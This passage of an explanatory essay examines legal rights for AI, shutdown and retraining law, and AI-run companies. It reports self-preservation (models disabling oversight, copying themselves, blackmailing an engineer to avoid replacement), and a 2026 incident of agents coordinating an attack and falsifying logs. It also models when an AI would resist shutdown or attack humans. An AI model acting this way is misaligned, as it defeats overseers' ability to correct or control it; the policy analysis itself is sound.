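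Greater strength could change the other numbers too. In the original matrix, the two sides have a total of 6,000 if they stay at peace, and a surprise attack destroys 1,000 of that. An AI strong enough to win without destroying anything would get the full 6,000. If it were sure of victory, it would stay peaceful only if it expected more than 2,000 trades.

Salib and Goldstein argue that only an extremely powerful AI would have no reason to cooperate. It would have to be able to win a war with few losses and almost no risk, before humans could destroy the resources it wanted, or have no use for human work. They add that a more capable AI may gain more from trade, because its own time becomes more valuable. But by their own test, an AI only has to expect more from war than from trade to prefer war, and in this example that happens at 60%.

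They also suggest that humans could keep up by investing in defences, such as an imperfect off-switch or a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips after an AI takeover. The table shows why even an unreliable defence could help. If an AI had an 80% chance of winning, an off-switch that defeated half of its otherwise successful attacks would reduce that to 40%, and trade would again be the better choice. But the AI would have to trust people not to use the switch without good reason, or it would have more cause to attack first.

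War could also begin before the AI reaches the break-even point. Suppose its chance of winning is 50% today and both sides expect it to be 80% in two years. Humans might decide to attack now, while they have an even chance, and an AI that predicted this would want to attack first. When Filan raised this danger, Salib said people should be "medium worried" about it and that AI rights were not a complete solution to AI risk. He thought the problem was serious only if both sides could foresee a time fairly soon when there would be nothing more to gain from trade.

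Salib also pointed out that strong countries usually trade with weak ones instead of conquering them. The United States could seize Guatemala's natural resources without much military difficulty, but it buys Guatemalan coffee. Trade may have made conquest unnecessary, but it did not leave Guatemala in control of its own affairs. In 1954 the CIA helped overthrow the country's elected government after it took land from an American fruit company.

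An example in the article shows how a peace deal could become worse for humans if an AI became more likely to win a war. In the example, war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side is equally likely to win. War is then worth 40% of the total to each, so both would prefer a peaceful deal that gave them more than that. If the AI's chance of winning rose to 90%, war would be worth 72% to the AI and 8% to humans. A deal would still be possible, but it would leave humans with no more than 28%.

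Property and contract rights could make a misaligned AI stronger, since it could spend its earnings on computing power or weapons. Salib and Goldstein accept that a moderately powerful AI could use its rights to become overwhelmingly powerful. They still think rights are much more likely to help than to harm, because in their model a moderately powerful AI without rights is practically certain to fight.

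The conclusion is less secure if war is unlikely to begin with. Suppose that without rights there is a 10% chance of war and humans would lose half the time, so the chance of disaster is 5%. If rights cut the chance of war to 6% but gave the AI time to become so strong that humans would be sure to lose, the chance of disaster would rise to 6%. If war were certain without rights, the chance of disaster would start at 50%, and rights that lowered it to 6% would be a large improvement. So people who disagree about how dangerous AIs would be under present law may reasonably disagree about whether to give them rights.

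### How good is the evidence?

The case for these rights rests on a model and on analogies with human history. Salib told Filan that the model was very simple, with two players and no discounting, and that these assumptions would all be false in the real world. He hoped that game theorists would work out when the argument holds.

The evidence that trade promotes peace among humans is more than anecdotal. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding that Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as to conflict.

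But trade doesn't always prevent war. Britain and Germany were major trading partners in 1914, and the article itself gives the First World War as a possible case of a country attacking before a rival grew too strong. The human traders in these studies also needed food and shelter and couldn't copy themselves. An AI might respond to the prospect of trade as they did, but these studies can't establish that.

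The article also cites tests in which versions of Claude and GPT-4 learned that other systems with different goals would replace them. Some tried to disable their oversight or copy themselves to another server. These results support the claim that an AI may resist replacement, but not that property rights would stop it from resisting. A more direct test would be to put models in the same situation, give some of them a contract that a court would enforce, and compare how often each group resisted.

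## Could an AI with rights still be switched off or retrained?

Salib and Goldstein would give AIs some protection against shutdown. Several prominent critics see that kind of protection as the best reason to deny AIs any rights.

### Why critics fear for the off-switch

In December 2025 Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of modern AI, told the Guardian that giving AI models rights "would mean we're not allowed to shut them down", according to Future of Citizenship's *Thanks to Rights-Balancing, We Don't Need to Choose*. He argued that models already showed signs of self-preservation in experiments. Fortune (2025) reports that earlier that year he had cited a test in which Claude 4, an Anthropic model facing replacement, tried to prevent it by blackmailing an engineer. Landymore, in *Drive to Survive*, takes Bengio to mean that AIs with rights might turn against people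 before anyone could shut them down.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari is more concerned about what AIs could do with legal status. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he compared AIs to immigrants who could own property, file lawsuits and run businesses once recognised as persons, according to dig.watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*. He wants a global ban on legal personhood for AI. Future of Citizenship's *Yuval Harari called for a global ban on AI legal personhood* replies that corporate personality is a fiction that courts can take away. Alexander and Simon also attribute to Harari and the physicist Max Tegmark, who shared a Davos panel with him, the view that granting robots rights and then building superintelligence would be "the dumbest thing we've ever done in human history".

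*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) opposes any legal personhood for AI and demands that human operators be able to shut powerful systems down "promptly". Tegmark coordinated the declaration, and more than 900 people have signed it, including Bengio.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, signed it too, but his own argument is mostly about how companies train AI. In *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026), he writes that rights and personhood would make AI "much harder" to align and contain, and that controlling a system that believes it has rights "may well be impossible". He objects to Anthropic training Claude on a document that treats the model's moral status as an open question. But in November 2026 he said he would consider rights for AIs if he saw evidence that they were conscious, according to Landymore's *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights* (2026).

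Lawyers can test Bengio's claim because it is about what the law would permit. Suleyman's worry would remain even if the law permitted every shutdown, because an AI that expected to have rights might resist anyway.

### Three ways a right could obstruct a shutdown

Suppose an AI runs a city's water system, and engineers find signs that it is hiding faults from them. The city wants to switch it off.

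A right to continued existence would be the most direct obstacle. Like the human right to life, it would require the city to have a very strong reason for deleting the AI, and the availability of a cheaper one would not be enough. The right might also forbid switching the AI off for a month, depending on how the law defines existence.

Property rights would obstruct a shutdown less directly. The US Constitution forbids the government to take property without due process, or to take it for public use without fair compensation. These rules already protect a company that owns an AI. If the water AI owned the servers it ran on, the rules would protect the AI too, and the city could not simply seize the machines. But governments do not always have to pay for destroying something dangerous. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court let Virginia order landowners to cut down red cedars that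 carried a disease harmful to apple orchards, without paying them for the value of the trees. If a private data centre cut off a paying AI customer, the AI could sue for breach of contract.

Standing could delay a shutdown even if the AI had a weak case, because the AI, or somebody acting for it, could ask a judge to block the shutdown during the lawsuit. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, and an order made without hearing the other side normally lasts up to 14 days. To get a longer order, the AI would have to show that it was likely to win, that it would otherwise suffer harm that a later judgment could not repair, and that the order would serve the public interest. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), the Supreme Court let the Navy keep training with sonar that might injure whales, because the public interest in the training outweighed the harm.

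A plaintiff with standing also needs a law to sue under. In *Naruto v. Slater* (2018), a federal appeals court accepted that a macaque had constitutional standing to sue over photographs it had taken of itself. The macaque still lost, because Congress had not given animals the right to sue for copyright infringement.

A legislature could grant some of these rights and withhold others. For example, it could let an AI sue for money after a shutdown but forbid courts to delay the shutdown itself. US tax law works roughly this way: a taxpayer usually has to pay a disputed bill first and sue for a refund later. If the AI were only a juristic person, such a rule would probably be enough to stop courts from delaying a shutdown. If it were a natural person with constitutional rights, Congress would have much less freedom to keep it out of court.

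### Balancing the AI's rights against human safety

Alexander and Simon answer Bengio on the assumption most favourable to him, that some future AI is a natural person with a right to "continuity of existence" that no state can revoke. They do not think today's language models qualify, and they do not recommend building an AI that would.

This right would protect the AI from permanent deletion and let it keep a persistent state and a single identity. The city could switch the water AI off without infringing any of these protections if it stored the AI's weights and memory. Like quarantine or pre-trial detention, the shutdown would restrict only liberty, which is a weaker right. Suspension might even be gentler than detention, because a suspended AI would experience nothing, while a prisoner ages and lives through the lost years.

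Courts often balance one person's rights against another's. In 2004, the European Court of Human Rights weighed Princess Caroline of Monaco's privacy against the freedom of the press after magazines published photographs of her private life. It ruled for her because the pictures contributed little to public debate. Courts that balance rights this way also ask whether a milder measure would do. If suspending an AI that runs a water supply would keep the water safe, deleting it would go further than necessary.

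On this account, Bengio is wrong about shutdown but partly right about deletion. Alexander and Simon accept that rights would make it legally difficult to make a temporary suspension permanent. They also accept that some risk would remain, since a suspended AI might cause harm again if someone restarted it. Someone might also steal the stored copy.

Storage need not be prohibitively expensive. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Alexander and Simon cite this as proof that storage is practical. But the promise does not cover a working agent's memories or unfinished tasks.

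The proposed procedure would start with a specialised AI that monitors AI persons but is not a person itself. If it detected certain signs of danger in one of them, it would suspend that AI at once. A board of humans and AI persons would then decide whether to restart it. The suspended AI could not speak for itself, so it would have named a representative in advance, much as people appoint someone to decide for them if they fall into a coma. Further reviews would follow at regular intervals. If the AI had already done serious harm, it would face a trial with a higher burden of proof, and the punishments might include deletion. Deletion would be held to the same standards as the death penalty, which many countries have abolished.

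However, Alexander and Simon suggest that an AI should have to show a robust inclination to behave morally before a state recognises it as a natural person. An AI that nobody could align would probably not qualify, so no right would protect it from deletion. This removes some of the worst cases, but officials would have to judge which AIs qualify, and an AI they wrongly rejected would want a hearing. An AI might also pass the test and become dangerous later, when the state could no longer withdraw its status.

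### A hearing before or after?

American courts decide how much of a hearing somebody deserves with a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Officials had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reviewing his medical file, without first letting him argue his case in person. The Supreme Court weighed three factors. Alexander and Simon cite the test but do not apply it factor by factor, which might look like this:

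| Factor | Eldridge's benefits | Suspending an AI |
|---|---|---|
| What the person could lose | Income during the wait, with back pay if he won | Time out of operation; with deletion, everything |
| The risk of a mistake, and how far more safeguards would reduce it | Fairly low, because doctors' reports decided most cases | Unknown, because nobody can reliably read an AI's goals |
| What more safeguards would cost the government and the public | Hearings, and benefits paid to people who did not qualify | Hearings, and any harm the AI does before one |

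The Court held that a full hearing after the payments stopped was enough for Eldridge. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, it had required a hearing before officials cut off welfare, because a family with no other income might not be able to eat while it waited. By this logic, suspending an AI resembles stopping Eldridge's payments, since a later hearing can remedy most of the loss. Deletion would need a hearing first, because nobody could undo it.

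Danger can also justify acting before a hearing. In 1908 the Court let Chicago officials seize and destroy, without a hearing, poultry they believed was rotten, because the owner could sue for its value afterwards. That precedent fits an AI that is property, but it fits badly if the AI is treated as a natural person, because money paid after a deletion would not bring the AI back.

The later hearing must also come soon. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a racehorse trainer for 15 days after one of his horses failed a drug test. The Supreme Court accepted the immediate suspension, but found the law unconstitutional because it didn't guarantee a hearing before the 15 days were over.

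### What a month's delay could cost

An invented example shows why the order matters. Suppose the water AI has a 1% chance each day of causing a disaster with a loss of 1,000. If the city must first hold a hearing that takes 30 days, the chance of a disaster in that time is about 26% (1 − 0.99^30), and the expected loss is about 260. Even a 14-day restraining order would bring an expected loss of about 131.

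Suspending the AI first avoids this loss, but the engineers may be wrong about the danger. Suppose the AI does work worth 2 units a day. If it is harmless, a 30-day suspension loses 60 units of work. For waits of different lengths, the table compares the loss from suspending a harmless AI with the loss from leaving a dangerous one running. It also gives the probability of danger above which suspending first has the lower expected loss.

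| Time until the hearing | Expected loss if a dangerous AI stays on | Loss if officials suspend a harmless AI | Suspend first if the chance of danger is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10 | 2 | 17% |
| 7 days | 68 | 14 | 17% |
| 30 days | 260 | 60 | 19% |
| 90 days | 595 | 180 | 23% |

The threshold in the last column barely changes with the length of the wait, because a longer wait makes both mistakes more expensive. A city that could hold hearings within a week would therefore save money whether it suspended first or not. The threshold depends much more on the size of the possible disaster. If the loss were 10,000, suspending first would be cheaper whenever the chance of danger was above about 2%.

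At such a low threshold, most suspensions would be mistakes. Suppose 10,000 AIs have rights and 10 of them are dangerous. A monitor that catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others would suspend 9 dangerous AIs and about 100 harmless ones. Only about 8% of the suspended AIs would be dangerous, which is too few to justify suspension when the loss is 1,000 but more than enough when it is 10,000. The due process test allows for so many mistakes because a grave public danger can outweigh a high risk of error. The harmless AIs, or the owners of their unfinished work, would reasonably ask for compensation.

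The standard of proof at the hearing is a harder problem. Suppose the board finds a 40% chance that the water AI is dangerous. Restarting it would bring an expected loss of 4 a day for work worth at most 2, so the city should leave it off. But under *Addington v. Texas* (1979), a state must prove its case by "clear and convincing" evidence before it may commit a person to a mental hospital indefinitely. Courts put no percentage on that phrase, but 40% would certainly fall short. Alexander and Simon suggest that the government should perhaps have to justify each continued suspension. If courts applied the standard they use for humans, they would have to restart some AIs that are probably harmless but still far too risky to run.

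Alexander and Simon say that humans might deserve extra protection as a vulnerable group, which could support a lower standard of proof. They regard relying on prediction as perhaps the most controversial part of their scheme. American law has precedents, such as statutes that keep some sex offenders locked up after their sentences because they are likely to offend again. But courts have tolerated these statutes for small groups of people who had usually already committed a crime, so they give weaker support for suspending an AI that has done nothing yet.

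### The models Anthropic withdrew in June 2026

The US government has already made a company withdraw AI models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to take its two most advanced models out of use, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, which Lawfare published in October. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. An executive order that month had described the government's access to new models as voluntary and said it created no licensing requirement, but the Lawfare article calls the result a licensing system in practice.

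In Alexander and Simon's terms, this was closer to suspension than deletion, since the models came back. The models were property, so nobody had to consider their interests, and the company that could withdraw them obeyed.

Anthropic was the obvious party to contest the order. Since the Constitution protects a company's property, Anthropic could have argued that the government owed it a hearing before the withdrawal or soon afterwards. It would have had fewer legal arguments than most regulated companies, because the main export control statute exempts decisions made under it from the usual law on challenging federal agencies. Anthropic could still have made constitutional claims or argued that officials exceeded their powers. Customers who had built products on the models also lost something, but their first claim would normally be against Anthropic under their contracts, which may well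 have allowed for a government order.

With standing, the models could have sued even if Anthropic preferred not to. That could matter because a company that needs the government's goodwill may accept an order it thinks unlawful. But the models would still have needed a right to enforce. If they had relied on a right to continued existence, they would probably have lost, because the withdrawal would have left them intact. With property rights, they might have claimed 19 days of lost earnings. A judge would have been reluctant to block the order while the case was pending, because a reversible withdrawal is not usually an irreparable harm and courts tend to defer to the government on national security.

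Making the models natural persons could have changed more. Export controls mainly restrict goods, software and technology. If a model had been a person, the department might no longer have been able to treat its weights as a controlled item, and would have needed another legal power, such as a quarantine law written for AI. A legislature would have to create the off-switch that Alexander and Simon defend before recognising the first AI person, or officials could find that their existing powers no longer applied.

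### Copies and collective action

An order to suspend an AI assumes that the AI is a single entity. Alexander and Simon accept that language models fit this assumption badly, because many copies of one model run at once. They think a robot whose memory is stored only in its own hardware would be easier to treat as a single person. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, oppose personhood for frontier AI and argue that its "swarm-like nature" makes this problem worse.

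If an AI's right to existence belonged to its weights, a city could shut down a thousand running copies as long as it kept the weights file. If the right belonged to each copy with its own memories, the city would have to store every copy's state and might have to give each one a hearing. An AI that expected trouble could then protect itself by making more copies. A statute could limit this by letting one hearing cover every copy with the same suspected defect, as a product recall does, and by refusing new rights to copies that an AI made without permission.

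Copies of an AI might also care less about their own suspension than about the group's success. Suleyman describes a 2026 incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face. One agent was told to go ahead only if it accepted what the agents called "permadeath". A promise to restart each agent later would have little effect on a group prepared to sacrifice its members.

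### An AI that resists

The law can permit people to switch off an AI without ensuring that they can do it. Alexander and Simon acknowledge that safety researchers worry mainly about whether a capable AI will let people turn it off. They argue that a guaranteed review and restart would help, because the AI would have less to lose by complying. Meditations on Digital Minds' *On Bengio and Elmoznino's "Illusions of AI consciousness"* similarly argues, against Bengio, that denying a misaligned AI any right to self-preservation could make it less likely to cooperate.

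Suppose the water AI values its future operation at 100, has a 20% chance of escaping if it resists shutdown, and expects to be deleted if the escape fails. Resisting is then worth 20. If shutdown means deletion, complying is worth nothing, so the AI resists. If shutdown means suspension with an 80% chance of a restart, complying is worth 80, so the AI does better to comply.

But a right against deletion might also protect AIs that tried to escape and failed. If a failed escape left the AI with the same 80% chance of a restart, resisting would be worth 84 (20 for the chance of success plus 64 for the chance of a later restart), slightly more than the 80 for complying. The law would therefore have to treat resistance more harshly than compliance. If a failed escape cut the chance of a restart to 50%, resisting would be worth only 60.

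The promise also has to be credible. If boards almost never restarted suspended AIs, an AI would learn to treat suspension as deletion, but if they restarted AIs readily to keep the promise credible, they would release some dangerous ones. Alexander and Simon want governments to fund research into repairing suspended AIs, which could ease this conflict if the repairs worked. Voters might not want to pay for the research, particularly after a disaster.

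The reply is strongest for an AI that is fairly patient, cares about its own future and believes what courts promise. Suleyman worries that training an AI to think of itself as a holder of rights could make it see any suspension as an injustice. Experiments could test which effect would be larger by comparing otherwise similar models that had and had not learned about such guarantees.

### Judges who need an AI's help

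A judge could not tell from a model's weights whether it planned to poison the water. Alexander and Simon have in mind a monitor something like Scientist AI, a system that LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded, plans to build. Fortune reports that the system would give the probability that an answer is right instead of a definite answer. Probabilities would suit a hearing about risk, so Bengio's project might supply the evidence in a system of AI rights.

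The monitor would not be a legal person, so officials could switch it off, retrain it or test it without a hearing. But if people could not check its reasoning, the board would mostly be deciding whether to trust it. A second monitor would help only if it made different mistakes, and two systems trained on similar data might miss the same things. AI persons on the board would also be a problem, because they might sympathise with a suspended AI or run on the same model.

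The evidence might also be false. According to Suleyman, the agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified transcripts of their commands and edited their logs. A city would need to keep records on machines outside the water AI's control. The board would also need a rule for cases where nobody could tell whether the AI was dangerous. If the government had to prove danger, the AI would be switched back on in those cases. If the AI could poison a city, it would be safer to leave it off and hold the next review sooner.

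Rights could prevent officials from collecting the evidence at all. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) warns that political rights for AI systems might forbid intrusive monitoring or deceptive tests, such as telling a model that nobody is watching. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel defends AI rights, but his *Debatable AI Persons* accepts that even partial legal protections would hamper testing, confinement and shutdown. Missing evidence may be a more serious danger than the one Bengio described, because a city with full authority to suspend a dangerous AI might never use it if a privacy rule kept the engineers from discovering the danger.

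### Retraining a holder of rights

Suspending the water AI stops it from hiding faults but does not make it honest, so its owner may also want to retrain it. At present the owner would not need a reason. If the AI were a natural person, the ban on slavery would presumably mean that nobody owned it and that only the state could order retraining, with a good reason and after a hearing. Developers retrain models routinely, so this would be a much larger change than requiring a hearing after an emergency shutdown.

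Alexander and Simon compare compulsory retraining to the psychiatric treatment that courts sometimes impose on people. In *Washington v. Harper* (1990), the Supreme Court let prison staff give antipsychotic drugs to a mentally ill prisoner against his will, because he was dangerous and the treatment was in his medical interest. The medical-interest condition would be hard to apply to an AI. A doctor can compare a patient with the same person in good health, but a badly trained AI may never have had better goals to return to.

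Retraining might also replace the being that holds the rights. Suppose the city changes the water AI's weights so that it reports every fault. If the AI keeps its memories and most of its aims, it still seems to be the same AI with one bad habit removed. If the retraining changes almost everything it wants, the old AI may have ceased to exist. A court that took this view would treat drastic retraining like deletion. Alexander and Simon call for the strictest scrutiny by courts and prefer education to anything like brainwashing, but they don't give judges a test for how much change is too much.

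This could leave people able to switch an AI off but unable to correct it. The city would have to keep a dangerous AI suspended until somebody invented a repair that did not alter it too much. If nobody did, the suspension would become permanent, which Alexander and Simon themselves consider equivalent to deletion. The Supreme Court case *O'Connor v. Donaldson* (1975) suggests how easily a temporary measure can last. A Florida hospital had confined Donaldson for almost 15 years although he was not dangerous.

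The city has some ways around the problem. It could restart the AI without access to the valves, which would restrict it without changing what it wants, much as a court sets conditions for bail. It could offer the AI a choice between retraining and staying off, although consent given under that pressure would be doubtful. Or it could store the original and retrain a copy. That would give the city a safer AI without destroying the original, but the original would still have a claim to a review, and the copy might be a new person with rights of its own.

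A developer could avoid all this by retraining an AI before it qualified as a person, or by never building one that would. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* asks companies not to design AI systems that would deserve personhood. Alexander and Simon say that a ban on building such systems may well be plan A, and offer their scheme as plan B in case somebody builds one anyway.

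## Could AI-run companies gain power that people cannot take back?

An off-switch gives officials power over one AI at a time, so it would do less to stop AI-run companies from gradually growing rich, winning court cases and helping to write the rules they operate under. In *The Rights Monster*, neuroscientist Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre argue that almost any right granted to AI would lead to further rights until humans lost power. Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns for tighter control of AI.

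### How the slope is supposed to work

Hoel and Aguirre think an entity deserves natural personhood only if it has a unified, lasting consciousness that can suffer and enjoy things. They argue that current AI systems lack this, even if they are conscious in some other way. This is the only conclusion about consciousness that their legal argument relies on. If they are right, any power that AI systems gained through legal rights would be a loss for humans and would benefit nobody who deserved it. Someone who disagrees about consciousness can still accept the legal argument, but would have to weigh the AI's interests against the human loss.

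In a summary of *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, Hoel (2026) writes that AI rights "inherently mean loss of control", because rights free their holder from control and give it power to act. He adds that companies have collected many person-like rights over several hundred years, and that an AI that runs a company inherits them all at once, including the right to spend money on elections. Hoel expects that proposals like Delaware's could start this process in 2027. The worry is older than Delaware's bill. *Could an artificial intelligence be considered a person under the law?* (Yampolskiy, 2018) had already discussed Bayern's LLC method alongside the speech and religious rights of American corporations.

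Hoel expects some AI systems to use whatever rights they have to get more. Unlike a company, a chatbot can plead for itself, and people readily treat it as human. The process could end with AI systems holding the full rights of natural persons. If these included the vote, AIs could outnumber human voters by copying themselves.

The claim about loss of control is too broad. Alexander and Simon make a good case that even strong rights can coexist with an off-switch. A company's right to sue its suppliers does not reduce the control of an owner who can close the company.

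The word "inherits" also obscures the difference between companies whose AI manager can be replaced and those whose AI manager cannot. When a finance director buys a political advert with company money, the right to do so belongs to the company, and the director can no longer use it after leaving the job. An AI manager would be in the same position if its owner could replace it, as Delaware's draft allows. But in Bayern's memberless company nobody could replace the program, so it could use the company's rights for as long as the company lasted.

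Some evidence suggests that people will campaign for AI systems. Brakel (2026), in *Should AIs be people too?*, written for Aguirre's institute, mentions the "Save 4o" campaign against OpenAI's replacement of a model, and a funeral for Claude 3 Sonnet that more than a hundred people attended. But these campaigners are far from a majority. Brakel also cites a June 2026 poll in which 77% of registered US voters said AI should always be a tool under human control, while 11% said advanced systems should eventually be eligible for rights or personhood.

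The right to vote therefore looks like one of the least likely to follow, though companies have occasionally had it. Newark, Delaware, let companies that owned property vote in a 2018 referendum, and one property manager cast 31 votes through different LLCs. The town then changed its rules.

### Rights that judges added

Judges gave American companies most of their constitutional rights. In 1886 the Supreme Court accepted, without hearing argument on the point, that the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection covered a railway company. The states had ratified that amendment after the Civil War mainly to protect people freed from slavery. In 1978 the Court struck down a Massachusetts ban on corporate spending in referendums, and in 2010 *Citizens United* protected independent corporate spending in candidate elections. Montana had banned such spending since 1912, after copper companies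 came to dominate its politics. The Court overrode that law in 2012 without a hearing.

Whether a company with no people in it would share this protection depends on why companies have it. The Court has sometimes reasoned that speech deserves protection because the public benefits from hearing it, whoever the speaker is. That reasoning would cover adverts from a company with no people. At other times the Court has described a company as a way for people to act together, and has said that its rights exist to protect those people. The Court relied on this second view in its 2014 ruling on religion, and the same view would give a judge a good reason to refuse those rights to a company run only by software. In a 2024 case about social media, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether constitutional protection might weaken when a company leaves decisions about content to AI.

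AI companies already appeal in court to the public's interest in hearing speech. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Schneier, 2026) describes a lawsuit against Character.AI by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after months of conversation with its chatbot. The company argued that its users had a constitutional right to receive the chatbot's words. Judge Anne Conway did not accept this argument in May 2025, but she was deciding only whether the case could go ahead, so other courts may still disagree. OpenAI has also pleaded the First Amendment, which protects free speech, in a lawsuit over a 16-year-old's suicide.

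These companies claimed rights for themselves and their users, not for the software. But Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, thinks lawyers could use the case law on business corporations to argue for AI personhood, because law develops by analogy.

A legislature that grants AI an economic right might therefore be unable to keep that right purely economic. For example, if an AI held its property through an American company, the company could use *Citizens United* to challenge Salib and Goldstein's suggested ban on investing in political influence.

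### Money that nobody takes out

The right to spend money on elections matters more if AI-run companies become rich. Ordinary companies can also exist indefinitely, but staff and shareholders keep taking money out of them through wages and dividends. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, writes in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (2025) that big investors pressure managers to deliver returns immediately or lose their jobs, which he gives as a reason to expect careless use of AI. A memberless company run by software would have no shareholders and perhaps no staff, although it would still have to pay taxes and buy computing power.

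In a hypothetical example, two companies start with $10 million each and earn 10% a year after tax. One pays half its profit to its owners, while the other has no owners and keeps all its profit.

| | After 20 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays out half its profit | $27 million | $115 million | $1.3 billion |
| Keeps everything | $67 million | $1.2 billion | $138 billion |

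But few businesses earn 10% a year for a century. If rivals could run the same AI, competition would turn most of the wage savings into lower prices for customers.

Britain had a similar scare in the 1790s, when Peter Thellusson, a London merchant, left a fortune of more than half a million pounds to accumulate until all the male descendants living at his death had died. Some people feared it would grow to tens of millions, and in 1800 Parliament limited such arrangements, in most cases to 21 years. The law did not apply to Thellusson's own will, but when the accumulation ended in the 1850s, lawsuits and poor management had consumed nearly all the growth.

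An AI might manage money better than Thellusson's trustees did, but in most proposed designs it would not keep what it earned. If Mary owns an AI-run company, she can take out the profits, and her heirs can close or sell it. Such companies might make a few people extremely rich, which would be a political problem, but a government could tax them. But human ownership doesn't guarantee accountability. Strine points out that shareholders often earn back more than their whole investment from companies that never pay for all the damage their products cause.

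### From money to rules

Strine thinks companies already have too much influence over the laws that are meant to restrain them. Big companies can outspend ordinary people because they are spending other people's money. Since *Citizens United*, he writes, large amounts of corporate money have gone into American politics, mostly to persuade officials to regulate companies the way the companies want. An AI-run company would have the same reason to spend, and it might try to change the rules that let people shut it down.

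An AI-run company might also find it easier to persuade people. Brakel notes that speech takes an AI system almost none of the time and effort it takes a human. He expects AI systems with free speech rights to challenge even modest rules in court, such as a requirement to label AI-generated content, and thinks some of these challenges might succeed.

Strine proposes three restrictions on corporate political spending. A large majority of shareholders would have to approve a company's spending plan, companies could not give to partisan committees, and directors would have to check that recipients' views match the company's stated values. The ban on gifts to partisan committees could apply to any company, if the courts allowed it. The other two restrictions assume that a company has shareholders and directors who might object. An AIC has a single owner, so a vote would add little, and a memberless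 company has nobody who could vote. The law would have to bar companies from any political spending without human approval.

### What have legislatures taken back?

The main reply to Hoel and Aguirre is that legislatures can take away the rights they give companies. ECGI's *Personhood for AI Coming to a Jurisdiction Near You* argues that corporations have only the aspects of personhood that the law gives them. The law might let people sue a highly autonomous entity and let the entity buy insurance, but give it no other rights.

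History partly supports this. The East India Company once ruled much of India with its own army, and many members of Parliament owned its shares. Parliament still ended most of the company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813, stopped its remaining trade in 1834, transferred its territories to the Crown in 1858 and dissolved it in 1874. But this took six decades and a major rebellion, and Parliament promised shareholders a 10.5% annual dividend when it ended the company's trade.

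The Second Bank of the United States was easier to end, because Congress had given it a charter for only 20 years. The bank lobbied hard for renewal and had lent money to politicians and newspaper editors. Congress voted to renew the charter, but President Andrew Jackson vetoed the bill in 1832 and the charter ran out in 1836. Jackson only had to block the renewal, whereas he would have needed Congress to abolish a bank with a permanent charter. The bank obtained a new charter from Pennsylvania and carried on there until it failed in 1841.

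A legislature that grants a corporate charter can lose the power to change it unless it reserves that power. In 1816 New Hampshire tried to turn Dartmouth College, a private institution, into a state university. The Supreme Court held in 1819 that the college's charter was a contract, which the state could not rewrite on its own. Justice Joseph Story suggested that states could avoid this by reserving a power to amend when they granted a charter. States began to do this routinely, which is why they can usually apply new company laws to existing companies.

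Whether an American legislature can take back a right now depends mostly on which right it is:

| Right | Can a legislature take it back? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Existing as a company | Yes, if it reserved the power or set an expiry date | The Second Bank lost its federal charter in 1836 |
| Owning a particular type of property | Often, if companies get time to sell | North Dakota gave companies ten years to sell farmland in 1932, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in 1945 |
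| Giving money to federal candidates | Yes | Congress banned corporate donations in 1907 |
| Exercising religion | Yes, where the right comes from a statute | The 2014 ruling interpreted an act of Congress |
| Keeping property the government wants for public use | Only by paying fair compensation | The Constitution requires it |
| Spending independently on elections | No, without a constitutional amendment or a new Supreme Court ruling | Montana's ban failed in 2012 |

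ECGI's reply therefore works well for economic privileges but not for political spending in the United States. In *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court rejected the argument that a state may require a company to give up its freedom of speech in return for advantages such as limited liability and perpetual life. In 2025, campaigners in Montana proposed instead that the state stop giving companies the power to spend money on elections. The Court might well see this as the same bargain it rejected in *Citizens United*.

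Courts have also denied companies some rights. In 1906 the Supreme Court held that a company has no privilege against self-incrimination, so it cannot withhold its records on the grounds that they would incriminate it. An AI-run company would therefore have to hand over its agent's records. If the law treated the agent as a natural person, the agent might claim a right to stay silent.

Many other countries allow much tighter limits on corporate political spending, and Strine urges countries that prohibit it not to relax their rules. But taking a company's property can be expensive elsewhere too. The European Convention on Human Rights protects the possessions of companies as well as people. In 2014 the European Court of Human Rights ordered Russia to pay almost €1.9 billion to the shareholders of Yukos, an oil company that Russia had broken up through huge tax demands, but Russia did not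 pay.

### Would a ban be safer?

Hoel and Aguirre report that at least four US states explicitly prohibited AI personhood as of 2026. Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) examines the laws in Idaho and Utah, which stop courts, agencies and lawmakers from recognising AI systems, animals or natural features as legal persons. He sees these laws as a backlash against campaigns to expand personhood and expects more such laws.

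Laws that deny AI systems legal personhood offer less protection than they appear to. A later legislature can normally repeal them. They may also not cover Hoel's shortcut, because in an AI-run LLC the company is the legal person and the AI is only its manager. To block the shortcut, a state would have to pass a law on who may run a company.

A ban could also push AI-run companies to places with less oversight, especially since companies can choose where they register. Strine worries that small tax havens will sell liability protection to the investors and managers of AI businesses.

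But a company that moved abroad would have a much weaker claim to take part in American politics. US law bars foreign nationals, including companies organised abroad, from spending money on American elections, and the Supreme Court upheld the ban for foreign individuals in 2012. An offshore AI-run company might also be harder to sue for fraud than one under Delaware's supervision, so which location seems safer depends partly on whether one worries more about fraud or political influence.

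### Limits that have to come first

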